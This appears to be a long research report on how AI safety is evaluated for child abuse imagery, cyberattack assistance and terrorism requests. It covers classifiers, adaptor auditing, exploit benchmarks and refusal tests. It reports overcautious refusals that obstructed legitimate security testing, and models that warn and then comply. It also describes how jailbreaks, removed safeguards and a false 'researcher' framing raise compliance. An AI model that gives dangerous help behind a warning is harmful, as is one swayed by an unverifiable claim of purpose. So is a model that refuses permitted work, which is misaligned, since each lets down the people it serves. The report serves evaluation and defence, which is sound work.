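Developers normally look for a model's weaknesses by red-teaming it, or attacking it as a hostile user would. OpenAI explains that doing this with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful whatever the purpose and even if the attempt fails, so a model's refusal would not protect the tester.

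Researchers can still count how often a text model declines written requests, as in the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. For weapons and cyberattacks, evaluators also routinely remove a model's refusals and measure what it can do without them, but nobody can lawfully do this for images of child sexual exploitation. A developer about to publish an image model therefore cannot directly check whether its precautions worked or whether a little fine-tuning would undo them. The UK government gave this as a reason for changing the law, saying that developers cannot tell when safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

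### Training data, refusals and outside checks

Developers can filter a model's training data before training begins. OpenAI searches its data for CSAM and other material that exploits children, removes what it finds and reports confirmed CSAM to the authorities. The aim is to keep the model from learning to produce such material, which reduces the model's capability rather than teaching it to refuse.

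It is uncertain how well filtering the training data works. Detection tools miss some images, and a model can combine subjects it learned separately. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the material that the developer removed. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes offenders who adapt ready-made models with abuse imagery or the likeness of a particular child and sell the results to other offenders for significant profits.

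Users try to get round refusal training with invented stories and roleplay, and some upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them. OpenAI's main protection against such uploads is outside the model. The company compares each file with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a technique called hash matching, and runs a classifier from Thorn to find new material. If either tool detects likely abuse, OpenAI can stop the model from complying. Human experts review what the classifiers flag, and OpenAI bans the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports.

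Without these checks, an open-weight model that accepts images has to recognise the abuse itself and decline, using only what it learned in training.

A company that hosts a model can also try to change its users' behaviour. In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT that interrupt people who try to find abuse material, explain the consequences and direct them to specialist support. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company also removes the conversation, suspends the user's access for 24 hours, and responds to repeated violations with longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

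### OpenAI's image classifier

Hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified, so it misses newly generated ones. To detect those, a service needs a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be abusive. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier of this kind. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software, and OpenAI connected the classifier to ROOST's review tool, Coop, at launch.

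Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* compares two ways developers build these classifiers. Some train them on real abuse images held by organizations legally permitted to keep them. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling illegal material but misses abuse that lacks the expected cues. OpenAI took the first approach, and NCMEC gave it controlled access to data from past cases. OpenAI's classifier also indicates separately whether possible CSAM may be AI-generated. The classifier is free to use, but applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

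OpenAI tested the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52 flags instead of 100 raises precision, the share of flags that are correct, by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Neither figure gives the precision of either tool.

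Early partners reported more concrete numbers, but each partner measured something different. At fal, a platform for running image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision. SafetyKit measured recall, the share of abusive images that a tool catches, and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that depends partly on the company's own rules.

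Precision also depends heavily on how rare abuse images are. For this reason, as ROOST notes, OpenAI cautions in the card that results in real traffic can look very different from those on a test collection. Take a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 900 correct flags and one false one, for a precision of 99.9%. If it scans a million uploads, of which 100 are abusive, it catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless images, so its precision is about 8%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, a service without trained reviewers could accuse many innocent people.

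The most troubling result in the card is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues warn that if the test set reflects reality, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also object to the categories, since US racial labels do not measure what a child looks like.

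Even so, their overall verdict is favourable, because no other developer of such tools has published comparable figures and nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better. One of the five authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the praise is not entirely independent. The argument still holds, because a service can plan around a weakness it knows about. OpenAI also acknowledges that the classifier performs less well on images of the youngest children and has not been tested on video.

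For open-weight models, the classifier is useful mainly on online services where people upload, generate or share images. This is because it runs through OpenAI's API, and people who generate abuse images on a private computer will not submit them to it.

### Why refusals matter less for image generators

Image generators typically turn a written description into a picture. Many cannot converse and have not been trained to decline requests, so refusal training hardly applies to them. Companies that host generators place most of their safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5* describes a monitor that checks finished images and blocks those that violate its policy. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* lists hash matching, a CSAM classifier and other classifiers for detecting attempts to create sexual content involving children.

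Downloaded models lack this protection. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and works to remove it. The modification is often a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adaptor, a small file of changes that a user adds to a large model without retraining the whole model. Artists use adaptors to imitate a style, but offenders use them too, and the small files are easy to share. According to the UK government's factsheet, the Foundation found an anonymous webpage with links to adapted models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

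The apparent scale of the problem depends on whether a source counts images, videos or reports. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives the number of images and videos, while its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports, each of which can contain many images. The table adds the Foundation's count of videos, from the UK factsheet, and NCMEC's count of reports, from WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. The first two figures for 2024 marked "about" are calculated from the published percentage increases.

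| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Foundation with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Realistic AI-generated images and videos the Foundation assessed | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| AI-generated abuse videos the Foundation identified | about 13 | 3,443 | up 26,385% |
| Reports of AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC | 67,000 | more than 1.5 million | about 22 times as many |

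The 14% and 22-fold increases cannot both measure growth in the same thing. ROOST explains that hotline figures reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse exists. A handful of companies file the overwhelming majority of reports, so a change in one company's practice can change the total. The increase in videos is harder to dismiss as a change in reporting, since the Foundation had found almost none the year before.

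CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* describes a service through which under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025. Some of those fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing rather than AI.

### Auditing a model without producing an image

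Websites that host adaptors have usually relied on the uploader's description, user complaints and inspection of sample outputs. An offender can lie in the description, and nobody can lawfully inspect the output. Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn developed an alternative that examines the model's internal activity.

Their method, Gaussian probing, makes use of how most image generators work. These models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. The researchers attach the adaptor, feed in random noise without any prompt, and record the activity in one or more internal layers at each step. They never convert the result into an image. They then average the recordings:

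Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(Δ, νⱼ)

Here Δ is the set of changes the adaptor makes to the weights, νⱼ is one of m random inputs, T is the number of steps, and Hₜ is the internal activity at step t. Φ(Δ) is a list of numbers that summarises how the adaptor changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier, trained on adaptors whose purpose is known, uses these numbers to predict whether a new adaptor was trained on abuse material.

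The team first tried the method on legal material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, and varied the training conditions so that the classifier could not rely on differences in how the adaptors were trained. They used 1,024 random inputs per adaptor and tested three families of image model, with 860 million to 12 billion parameters. Gaussian probing reliably separated the two groups, even on datasets the classifier had not seen.

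A simpler method, which classifies adaptors using a compressed version of their raw weights, did better on some of the models. The researchers attribute this to traces of particular datasets in the weights, which would be of little use in classifying an adaptor trained on new data.

They then tested adaptors from public websites, and tested adaptors made for CSAM through organisations with legal authority to hold them. According to a press release carried by WebWire in July 2026, the method identified the CSAM adaptors with 100% accuracy. Other teams will find this hard to replicate because few people may lawfully possess the test material.

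A hosting site would also need a very low false-alarm rate. Civitai, one of the largest, has reported hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month. If a site screened 300,000 and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would have 300 harmless adaptors to review, and its staff could not settle doubtful cases by generating an image.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation and does not run the model. An adaptor's change to each layer is a matrix, a grid of numbers, and the method extracts the main direction in which that matrix pushes the layer's output (its leading left singular vector). It joins these directions into one long list and uses it to infer what subject the adaptor was trained on. Scaling the whole change up or down leaves the directions the same, so rescaling does not hide the subject from this method. Gaussian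 probing also withstands rescaling, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues.

The developers of Gaussian probing acknowledge that it detects adaptors trained directly on abuse material, but not harmful abilities that emerge when someone merges models or combines several adaptors. Someone also has to run it on a file before the file spreads, so it can help a public website but does nothing about adaptors that offenders exchange in private.

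### The UK's provision for authorised testing

The UK has changed the law on both the models and the testing. Making or possessing AI-generated CSAM was already a crime, but possessing a model adapted to produce it was not. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it should cover an adaptor. The offence applies only to images, so it doesn't cover a text model that writes abusive stories.

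The UK government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose general-purpose models offenders misuse. A hosting site is not liable either if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it knows. This gives image-free audits some legal force, because a site that runs one and gets a convincing result can no longer claim it did not know. The rule might also discourage careless sites from checking.

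The testing provision began as an amendment in November 2025. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that it would let authorised testers check whether a model can generate CSAM before its release, though some campaigners wanted the government to go further. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* states that ministers can designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers. An earlier draft allowed tests of image generators, and the amendment widened the power so that regulations could also give testers a defence to other relevant offences.

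The Act now contains that power, but it does not protect testers until ministers make the regulations. Most of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers choose. In July 2026, the law firm DWF advised police forces in *Crime and Policing Act* that only a first group of the Act's provisions had started. In late August, the official text still listed the image-generator offence as not in force. In the United States, OpenAI has backed a New York bill that would legally protect companies working to detect and prevent AI-generated abuse material.

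## Requests for help with cyberattacks

Models are much easier to test on cyberattacks than on child sexual exploitation. Evaluators can lawfully let a model attack a simulated company network to see how far it gets, but they may not generate child abuse material to find out whether a model will produce it. However, the rule for what a model should refuse is harder to write for cyberattacks, because defenders and attackers often need the same help.

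### Why the line is hard to draw

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to make software misbehave, and an exploit is code that does so. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix them. They often write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is dangerous and later shows whether the repair holds. Attackers also look for vulnerabilities and write exploits, but they don't repair the flaws.

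Security fixes are useful to attackers as well as defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's work on the subject, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, the successor to Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A programmer who maintains a browser also wants a model that can read a fix and work out what was wrong.

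A model trained to decline all such work fails the hospital's security team along with the criminal, and a model trained to accept it helps both. The trade-off can be put as an inequality. Suppose that a share q of the people who send a particular request are attackers, that helping a defender does an amount of good b, and that helping an attacker does an amount of harm h. The model sees the same text from everyone, so it has to treat them all alike. Helping does more good than harm only if

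(1 − q) × b > q × h, which is the same as q < b / (b + h)

If helping one attacker does 20 times as much harm as helping one defender does good, the model should help only when fewer than one sender in 21 is an attacker. Nobody knows these numbers for real requests, and the harm varies enormously with the target. But the wording of a request matters a lot because it can change the probability that the sender is an attacker. A stated plan to rob a bank raises that probability close to 1, while a technical question with no stated purpose leaves it near the share of attackers among people who ask such questions.

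### Plain requests and agent tasks

Some tests send the model a plain request for criminal help in a single message. Others run the model as an agent, meaning it uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal, usually inside a sealed test environment.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US centre CAISI wrote 30 plain requests for help with cyberattacks. Each states a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because so many cyber tasks are dual-use. A model can refuse these on the stated purpose alone, without judging the technical content. Its refusals are therefore good evidence that it turns away people who state such a purpose, but they reveal little about how it treats people who hide one.

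A task given to an AI agent may not include a reason for the request. ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The existence of a fix and the use of a copy reasonably suggest that this is research. But whoever runs the model controls all its input, so it can't verify that the signs of a test are genuine or find out who will keep the exploit.

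A refusal here shows that the model avoids this kind of work, even when a defender asks for it. If the model continues, it would probably do so for anyone who presented the task the same way, but this does not prove that it would knowingly help a criminal.

### Two results for GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that SaferAI judged the model to be a few months behind two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in these fields. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks.

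The comparison is usually described as a failure of GLM-5.2, and it is one for anyone worried about misuse. But SaferAI had a legitimate reason to run the benchmark, so Opus 4.7's refusals are also an example of a strict model obstructing people who work on security. Those refusals may not come from refusal training alone, since the public version of a closed model can include classifiers that block cyber work.

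CAISI's results look more favourable to GLM-5.2 at first, because the model refused most of the 30 malicious requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. This fits the model's score of at least 98% on StrongREJECT.

CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept ten in a row about 6% of the time. SaferAI's result makes a refusal rate that high less likely, as do other tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that safeguards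 barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but it usually did the task after only a few more attempts.

CAISI attributes the two results to how the tasks were framed. GLM-5.2 declines openly malicious requests, but its safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive work when the request does not sound malicious. A model could learn this behavior if most of the harmful prompts in its training were openly malicious.

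That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the tests also differed in format. The malicious requests were single messages, while the exploit tasks ran for many steps with tools. Refusals can weaken when a model works as an agent, even if the purpose is bad. Grok 4.20, for example, did far worse at refusing AgentHarm's malicious tasks than at refusing in conversation. CAISI changed the framing and the format together, so its results can't show which mattered more for GLM-5.2. Running the same exploit tasks with a criminal purpose stated at the start could answer that.

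GLM-5.2's lack of refusals matters more because the model is fairly capable. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the three American models without their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, which are on in the versions the public gets. Assuming that a model's help to an attacker is roughly its capability times the share of requests it accepts, Opus 4.8 would help less than GLM-5.2 does if it refused more than about 44% of requests, since 21.4 is 56% of 38.1.

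CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the published weights and added no filter, as a person who downloaded the model might. Because it did not test copies modified to remove refusals, it describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The unmodified model already refused hardly any requests for exploit development, so removing its refusals could make little difference there.

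### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates, so its first results are for the model as Moonshot served it. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights.

The main test was a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps from first access to final goal, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each model starts with access to the network and must work through the steps without human help. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

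Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven of ten. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would still complete at most one of ten attempts about 15% of the time. But a single success is enough to show that the model can do it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

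Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no defenders or defensive software, did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included. The average step reached is also a crude measure, because steps differ in difficulty. AISI notes that a model in these simulations may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

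On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI itself had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3 trailed the leading models most clearly on the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. It achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20.

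Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or attacks on the simulated network. The first results came from the model on its developer's own service, so a downloaded copy is unlikely to be stricter. The evaluators again tested the US models with their outer safeguards off, so the gap between step 17 and step 28.5 measures ability. An ordinary customer of the US companies might get much less help than those models gave in the test.

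### When carrying on may be correct

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may have been right not to refuse. The evaluators had permission, the network was a simulation, and fixes for the V8 flaws already existed. Companies pay security professionals to break into their systems and report what they find. A professional given one of these tasks would do it, and a model that refused would be useless for that job. On this view, the ideal refusal rate on ExploitBench is zero, as it is for the benign prompts in an over-refusal test.

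This is a good reason not to treat every completed exploit task as a safety failure. It is a weaker defence of these two models, because completing the task is evidence of good judgement only if the model would have stopped when there were signs that it lacked permission, and nobody tested that. To test it, an evaluator would need to set the same technical task twice, once with credible evidence of permission and once with signs that the target's owner has not agreed. FORTRESS pairs harmful and harmless prompts in a similar way. CAISI's 30 malicious requests offer some contrast, but they are different tasks in a different format.

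Open weights also change the trade-off between attackers and defenders. Refusing prevents harm only if it actually stops the attacker, and some attackers will remove the refusals or use another model. If s is the share of attackers whom a refusal would stop, the condition for helping becomes

(1 − q) × b > q × s × h

If the harm from helping an attacker is still 20 times the benefit of helping a defender, but a refusal stops only one attacker in ten, helping is worthwhile when fewer than one sender in three is an attacker. If refusals stopped every attacker, the threshold would be one in 21. Defenders can also remove refusals, so strict refusals hinder them less, though a hospital's IT staff will probably be slower to remove them than a criminal group.

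This makes a lenient policy easier to justify for an open model than for a closed one. The same reasoning depends on refusals not stopping many attackers, so it is also an argument against releasing the most capable models. The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, who opposes such releases, as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

Companies that keep their model weights private can avoid some of the problem by checking who is asking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of writing exploits. Registration gives some evidence of who sent a request, which the text of the request cannot provide. A penetration-testing firm can then get help that the AI developer's public models would refuse.

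According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company gave vetted security partners access during that time, after which anyone could download the model. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

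### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are weaker than closed ones, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before an equally strong model is available without safeguards. AISI and Epoch AI both estimate how far open models are behind by finding when the best closed models performed about as well as a given open model.

AISI used The Last Ones and 70 short tasks whose difficulty ranges from suitable for a technically minded beginner to suitable for an expert with ten years' experience. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used Epoch's index of cyber ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the top open model. The latest estimate, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones.

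| Date of estimate | Open model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Models released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new simulated networks | 4–5 months |

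The last figure is based on release dates. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and the Kimi model's weights came out in November. AISI encountered no refusals from the Kimi model and judges that the gap has stayed roughly the same since July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot's attempt to weaken the model's exploit writing is compatible with this result, because attacking a whole network requires many other skills.

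The October figure suggests that cyber is a relatively weak area for open models, compared with the four-month lag across all subjects that Epoch AI estimated in May. It does not show that open models fell further behind after July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

Attackers can become much more capable even if the gap between open and closed models stays steady. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest-ever jumps in cyber ability, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the gap could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps, and by December an open model had matched a closed model released after them. Open models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.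 DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

Some people who follow open models doubt that the danger is as great as these tests suggest. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. The evidence offered was that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level, with little public sign of disaster more than a month after its release. Lambert also notes that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, for example, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious web page.

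The comparison with Mythos is questionable. If Epoch's lag of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's launch in August, the model was level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos appeared. Many critical vulnerabilities were also disclosed in October, after Lambert first made the argument. Lambert still largely holds that view but is nervous about it, and doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because many of the people who report flaws are defenders who may be using the same models.

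## Requests for help with weapons

Weapons requests raise the same dual-use problem as requests about cyberattacks, but the people who ask for harmless reasons are more varied. They include hunters asking about rifles, quarry engineers asking about blasting, and crime novelists asking about many kinds of weapons. The possible harm also varies, from a stabbing to an epidemic, so a refusal rate that is high enough for one kind of weapon may be far too low for another.

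### Conventional weapons and CBRN weapons

Conventional weapons include knives, firearms and explosives. Attacks with them can kill many people, but much of the information about them is public, and a person can buy a knife without help, so a correct answer from a chatbot often adds little to what an attacker could already find.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are much harder to make. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, argue that chemical, biological and radiological attacks are rare largely because the weapons are difficult to make and deploy. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in them in the 1990s and early 2000s but has not yet shown a serious operational capability. If a lack of knowledge partly held such groups back, a single correct answer from an AI model could matter a great deal.

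An average refusal rate is a poor guide to CBRN risk. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for a piece of dangerous information and answers the other 1% correctly. If each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once. A company hosting the model would probably notice the refusals and close the account, but nobody monitors a model on a private computer. If the model also gives wrong answers, the person has to work out which one is right, and a novice may not be able to.

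Most of the knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons is ordinary science, so developers cannot solve the problem by having models refuse to discuss it. A doctor treating pesticide poisoning needs to know how the chemical affects nerves, and a vaccine researcher needs to know how a virus spreads. Developers therefore try to base refusals on the kind of help requested. A model may generally explain how a toxin harms the body, how doctors treat it or why a treaty bans it. It should refuse to help someone acquire restricted materials for a weapon, produce the weapon, fix a failed attempt or deliver it to victims. OpenAI's rule about answers that materially lower the barrier to a harmful act is one version of this approach.

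Troubleshooting is on the list because a model, unlike a textbook, can respond to a description of what went wrong. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that the information is often online already but that would-be attackers don't know how to put it into practice. But students and laboratory technicians also ask why an experiment failed, and someone can divide a weapons project into questions that each look harmless. Some developers filter hazardous biology out of the training data so that they rely less on the model's judgement.

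### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes the benchmark as the first AI test built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Tech Against Terrorism funded the work itself.

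The pilot covered 27 models, 23 with open weights and four closed, from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the open-weight models were copies whose safeguards outsiders had removed. The team listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. It wrote three versions of each request, one stating a wish to cause harm, one giving no purpose, and one claiming to come from a researcher. Each model received each version once, in English, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses on whether the model had complied and whether it had given usable help beyond what a web search would find.

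The models refused fully in 57% of responses and gave usable help in about a third (32%, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026)). The two modified copies complied with 89% and 100% of requests and appear to be included in the averages. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused fully about 61% of the time.

Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, ranked safest. The modified copies and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. An unmodified open-weight model can evidently refuse as well as a closed one, although only four closed models were tested, too few for a precise comparison. Closed models have also failed similar tests. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes one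 in which the US Government Accountability Office tried Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with about two thirds of requests about planning and operations by AI agents and about operational security (avoiding detection).

Some of these gaps are more worrying than others. Refusing to discuss knives would prevent little harm, and journalists and dissidents also need advice on avoiding surveillance. The result for improvised chemical weapons is more serious because these are CBRN weapons. The pattern probably arose because developers trained their models on the threats they expected, and bombs are the most obvious one.

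The results for each subject rest on few prompts, however. With 2,500 responses spread across 27 models and 26 subjects, each model gave only three or four responses per subject on average, or roughly one for each framing. Pooling the models gives about 96 responses per subject, but if all the models received the same prompts, those responses cover only three or four prompts. Different wording could change a subject's result considerably.

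Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a conservative floor because real users can rephrase a request or persist after a refusal. That is reasonable for the subjects it tested, but models may refuse more often on the subjects it left out. The organisation wrote the prompts, graded the answers and used the results to offer developers help with testing, so it has an interest in how they look. The results would be more convincing if a second team graded a sample of the same responses.

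A larger run in October tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. This standard is strict, since a model with a one-in-500 chance of giving such an answer to each request would fail about 45% of the time over 300 requests. Strictness makes sense where one answer could matter, but the share of models that failed is not comparable with the pilot's share of responses that gave usable help.

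All the modified copies in the larger run failed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* that one small Meta model scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards.

### Warnings followed by help

In 15% of the pilot's responses, the model opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway. The team calls this hedged compliance, and it was the largest category after full refusals. A scorer that only searched for refusal phrases could have counted these responses as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72% instead of 57%.

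At least some of the hedged responses, which began with a warning, were useful to an attacker. Full refusals and hedged responses made up 72% of all responses, leaving 28%, but 32% of all responses gave usable help. If no full refusals gave usable help, hedged responses must account for at least four percentage points of that 32%.

A model can apparently identify a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Training might produce this behaviour if the grader rewards cautious wording without checking what follows. Safe completions also mix caution with help but are supposed to leave out the dangerous detail, so a grader has to read the whole response to tell the difference.

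A test also has to measure how harmful the content is. *XGUARD* (2025), a benchmark for extremist content, grades severity because labelling content only "safe" or "unsafe" can put a vague ideological statement in the same class as instructions for an attack. ADL's *Safety Divide*, a study of open models by a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, gives separate scores for how often a model refuses and how often it produces harmful content.

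### The effect of stated intent

When the team changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The technical content stayed the same. (Both figures are lower than the 43% of all responses that were not full refusals, so "compliance" here probably excludes some hedged or partial answers.)

The result suggests that many models have learned to refuse partly by recognising when a user states a harmful purpose. In training, a model learns whatever separates the requests it should refuse from those it should answer. If most of the harmful examples state a bad purpose, that statement predicts the right response about as well as the dangerous content does, and is easier to detect. A model that relies on it will do well in training but fail when someone makes the same request without stating a bad purpose. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2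 fit this explanation, since the model refused openly malicious hacking requests but did not refuse any exploit tasks.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, offers a somewhat different explanation. He says post-training teaches a model both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and these aims conflict when a user claims to be a researcher. If the problem is a learned shortcut, developers need training examples of harmful requests that come with innocent-sounding reasons. They also need a clearer policy on what models may give unverified researchers if the problem is a conflict between aims.

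Some difference between the framings is justified because, as with cyberattacks, a stated wish to cause harm is evidence about the sender. A claim to be a researcher is much weaker evidence, since anyone can make it. Suppose one in 1,000 people who send a request intends harm. Half of the harmless people mention research, and so do 80% of the harmful ones, because they have learned that it works. About 1.6 in 1,000 of those who mention research then intend harm, so in this example the claim makes the request slightly more suspicious.

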